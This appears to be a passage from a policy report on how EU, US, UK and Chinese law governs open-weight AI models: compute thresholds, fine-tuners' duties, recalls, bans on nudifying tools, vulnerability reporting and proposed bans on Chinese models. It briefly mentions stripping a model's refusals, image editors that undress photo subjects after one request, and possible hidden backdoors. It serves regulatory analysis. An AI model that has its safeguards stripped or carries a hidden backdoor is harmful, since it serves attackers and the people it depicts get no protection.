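The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", normally the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider, and the first upload for download in the EU as putting the model on the market. A host such as Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on these duties by storing the file. The duties apply only to developers who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing for it, but they apply wherever in the world the developer is based.

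They also apply only to general-purpose models. The guidelines' rule of thumb covers models that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and that generate text, speech, images or video. Text includes computer code. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Fernhill Coder, the invented 7-billion-weight model from the section on faults, would cross the line if Fernhill trained it on 3 trillion tokens:

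6 × 7 billion × 3 trillion = 1.26 × 10^23

A model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, stays outside however much computing it took.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which contains the official text, and its *General FAQ*.

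| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
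| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models don't qualify as open source under these rules. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The MIT and Apache licences qualify. Research-only licences, such as the one for the first LLaMA, don't, and neither do licences that require large companies to negotiate separately, such as Meta's later Llama licences. The European Commission accepts restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate to the risk, so an OpenRAIL licence might qualify, though its ban on giving medical advice could be hard to justify.

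A developer can also lose the exemption by gating access to the model. The guidelines allow developers to verify users for safety reasons, but the Commission treats requiring personal data from people who download the model like charging a price, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A developer that uses its list of applicants to find customers would therefore lose the exemption.

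Some duties for models with systemic risk are poorly suited to published weights. Protecting weights against theft matters only until they are uploaded, and testing and risk reduction also have to happen mostly before then. For example, the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Meta, well above the threshold. Meta published it in July 2024. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and by then its weights will have been public for three years.

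Newer models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests. Open-source developers must also publish the summary, so the second group of requests could affect many publishers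 of open weights.

### People who fine-tune, merge or strip a model

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the new version. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Fernhill Coder, that threshold is 4.2 × 10^22 operations. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^17, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Merging and quantising normally involve no training.

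If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the general threshold instead, which is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A modifier who reaches it has to document only the changes and the new training data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models.

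The rule spares hobbyists from paperwork, and it makes sense for a fine-tune that changes a model's tone. It works poorly for safety-stripped models, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing and can make the model much more useful to an attacker. Under the guidelines, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". The European Commission could therefore argue that someone who strips a very capable model has changed its systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the deciding condition, so a modifier who relied on it would have a good defence. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

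### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

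New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York has enacted the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law bans open weights or requires developers to retrieve them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models under their control. Opponents feared that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, although the requirement in the final version did not cover copies on other people's machines. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

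These laws matter little for most repositories because few developers train on that scale. A person who fine-tunes a frontier model at home is not a frontier developer under California's definition, which depends on how much computing the developer itself uses or plans to use. A copy of a model with its safeguards removed can therefore be published without anyone having to report it to the state.

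### Whether an authority can order a recall

The European Commission can ask for one. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces, it may request a provider to do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
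- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission's AI Office may talk to the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

A company that runs a closed model could comply with a recall by switching the model off for European users, but a developer of open weights would have to rely on partial measures. It could delete its own repositories, write to everyone on its gated-access list, publish the hashes of the withdrawn files, and ask hosts to remove mirrors and quantised copies. It could also stop offering the licence to new users, but it usually could not cancel earlier recipients' permission.

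The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or disable its use, but it has no separate definition for models. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could comply by making a serious effort to have copies returned or disabled, even if thousands kept running. A stricter reading would require a result that no developer can deliver, and would in effect penalize developers for having published the weights.

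Article 93 also gives the Commission no power over others who hold copies. It applies to providers, and under the guidelines neither a host nor a redistributor who quantises a model becomes its provider. If the developer had closed down or was a foreign company that ignored the Commission, nobody else would have to carry out the recall. National authorities could still use the DSA to order a host to remove a model, but only if a law made the model illegal.

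The Commission is not known to have used this power by December 2026, although it has threatened to. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He mentioned two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed and therefore much easier to withdraw than models with public weights.

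American regulators have made companies delete models, but only models the companies still held. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed using its users' photos. Such an order would remove a developer's own copy of an open-weight model but not the copies others had already downloaded.

### Which tools for sexual images are illegal

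Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Someone who puts a system on the market breaks it in either of two cases:

- The system's purpose is to make such material.
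- The system foreseeably and repeatably makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards against this.

The second case matters most for general image editors. Most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress the person in a photograph after one short request, and a demo that does this probably falls under the second case. The regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. The standard is what is reasonable for the particular system. A filter that any user can turn off with one setting would be weak evidence of compliance, since under the regulation safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them without significant modification.

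The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people. It doesn't cover cartoons, nudes that don't show an identifiable person, or pictures made with the person's explicit consent. It also doesn't stop a developer from building the technical ability to make images.

It is less certain that the ban covers weights on their own. It applies to AI "systems", and under the AI Act a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. A hosted demo is plainly a system, but an adapter in a repository may not be. The lawmakers evidently had downloads in mind, though, because the regulation's introduction mentions open-source releases when it discusses how developers should respond to misuse, and several of its suggested safeguards change how a model is trained. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender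 violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so publishers of adapters may have to wait for an answer.

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, according to The Brussels Times, the Commission also used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifying apps. None of these services is a repository of model weights. The ban also covers people who use a system to make such images, but the AI Act does not apply to purely personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would therefore apply instead to a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home.

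The regulation lets hosts test models for child abuse material, but only where national law recognises a defence for acting with a legitimate purpose. Countries may provide this defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). A host would need to check the law of the country where its testers work.

Britain has taken a different approach to these tools, with a new criminal offence in the Crime and Policing Bill. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator for child sexual abuse, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). When the report was published, the bill was in its late stages in the House of Lords, and the foundation expected it to become law within weeks. The bill's definition includes electronic information made or adapted for this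 purpose, so it can cover an adapter that has never been part of an app. A general image generator does not meet the definition merely because someone could misuse it.

A law that covers possession has a practical advantage over one that regulates the market. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some trained to depict known victims. People on such a forum won't respond to a takedown notice, but the police could prosecute someone for having one of these models on a laptop.

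The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites that mainly carry users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. If a model's page showed a fake nude of an actress as a sample, she could have the image removed, but the Act would not require the host to remove the adapter that generated it.

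| Law | Status | Does it cover weights? | Does it cover a hosted tool? | Does it cover images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban in the AI Act | In application since 2 December 2026 | Unclear for weights alone | Yes | No |
| UK offence | Late-stage bill when the Internet Watch Foundation described it in 2026 | Yes, if made or adapted for child abuse images | Yes, on the same condition | No, but other laws do |
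| US Take It Down Act | In force; removal duty since 19 May 2026 | No | No | Yes |

The Internet Watch Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly criminalises image generators for child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors can charge people who make the images, though one district court held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated images. The EU was negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to make such images. The directive would bring EU law closer to the British offence and remove much of the uncertainty about adapters.

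### Who must report vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report some flaws to the authorities. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, while most of the other rules begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours
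2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available

The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The duty to report doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting.

Volunteers who write free software outside any business are not manufacturers under the act. The act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a widely used library. Stewards need a security policy, must cooperate with the authorities and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They can't be fined for failing to meet these duties. The article on stewards, like most of the act, applies from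 December 2027.

The act covers programs that load models if someone supplies them commercially, so a company would have to report an exploited flaw in its model-loading program. The act defines software as computer code, and a safetensors file contains none, so a weight file on its own probably falls outside the act, though the text is unclear and no court has settled the question. A repository that includes its own Python files does contain code, and weights built into a commercial product are part of that product.

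Suppose a company sells a programming assistant built on Fernhill Coder, and attackers learn how to make it produce unsafe database queries. The seller might have to report the flaw in its assistant. Fernhill, which published only the weights, could reply that it supplied no software. The seller's duty to tell whoever maintains a faulty component about the flaw begins only in December 2027, and it is likewise unclear whether weights count as a component.

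The law requires hosts to report little about their users' models. According to the act's introduction, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't amount to supplying it on the market. Hugging Face would have to report exploited flaws in software it supplies commercially, but not those in a user's upload.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

None of the laws above forbids developers from publishing a capable general-purpose model. In January 2025, the United States introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the controls before companies had to comply. Also in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it illegal for Americans to download Chinese models.

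SAN reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had debated barring American companies from Chinese AI models altogether, and that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. SAN described both as proposals under discussion.

Supporters of an American ban on Chinese models worry about depending on a rival country and about backdoors that Chinese developers could hide in the models. Current scanners can't rule out a backdoor. In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, over their use of Chinese models.

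Data protection, another reason people often cite, applies to fewer cases. In February 2025 South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from local app stores because the company had sent users' data abroad without consent. That chatbot was an online service, whereas a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers doesn't have to send the developer anything. A ban on Chinese online services could address the South Korean problem without restricting downloads.

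Opponents of a ban point to cost and security. SAN reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less to run than American alternatives. Nvidia argues that defenders need models they can inspect, change and run themselves, and that governments should treat open models as essential to cybersecurity. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion supports Nvidia's argument. Nvidia also sells the chips that open models run on, so it would profit if they remained popular.

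If the Chinese government restricted downloads, it could preserve a technical lead and keep strong hacking tools from foreign attackers. But it would also give up influence, because free weights have helped Chinese developers win the largest national share of downloads on Hugging Face. Foreign companies could keep using the versions they already have, so the restriction would affect them only as those versions fell behind newer ones.

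An American ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. A host could easily block the official Qwen and DeepSeek accounts, but Americans and Europeans have published many derivatives of those models, and a merged model may contain weights from several countries. To identify the models covered, hosts would have to rely on incomplete records of how models were derived or compare the weights. Banning every derivative would remove a large share of the repositories that independent developers work from, while banning only the originals would leave almost identical copies available.
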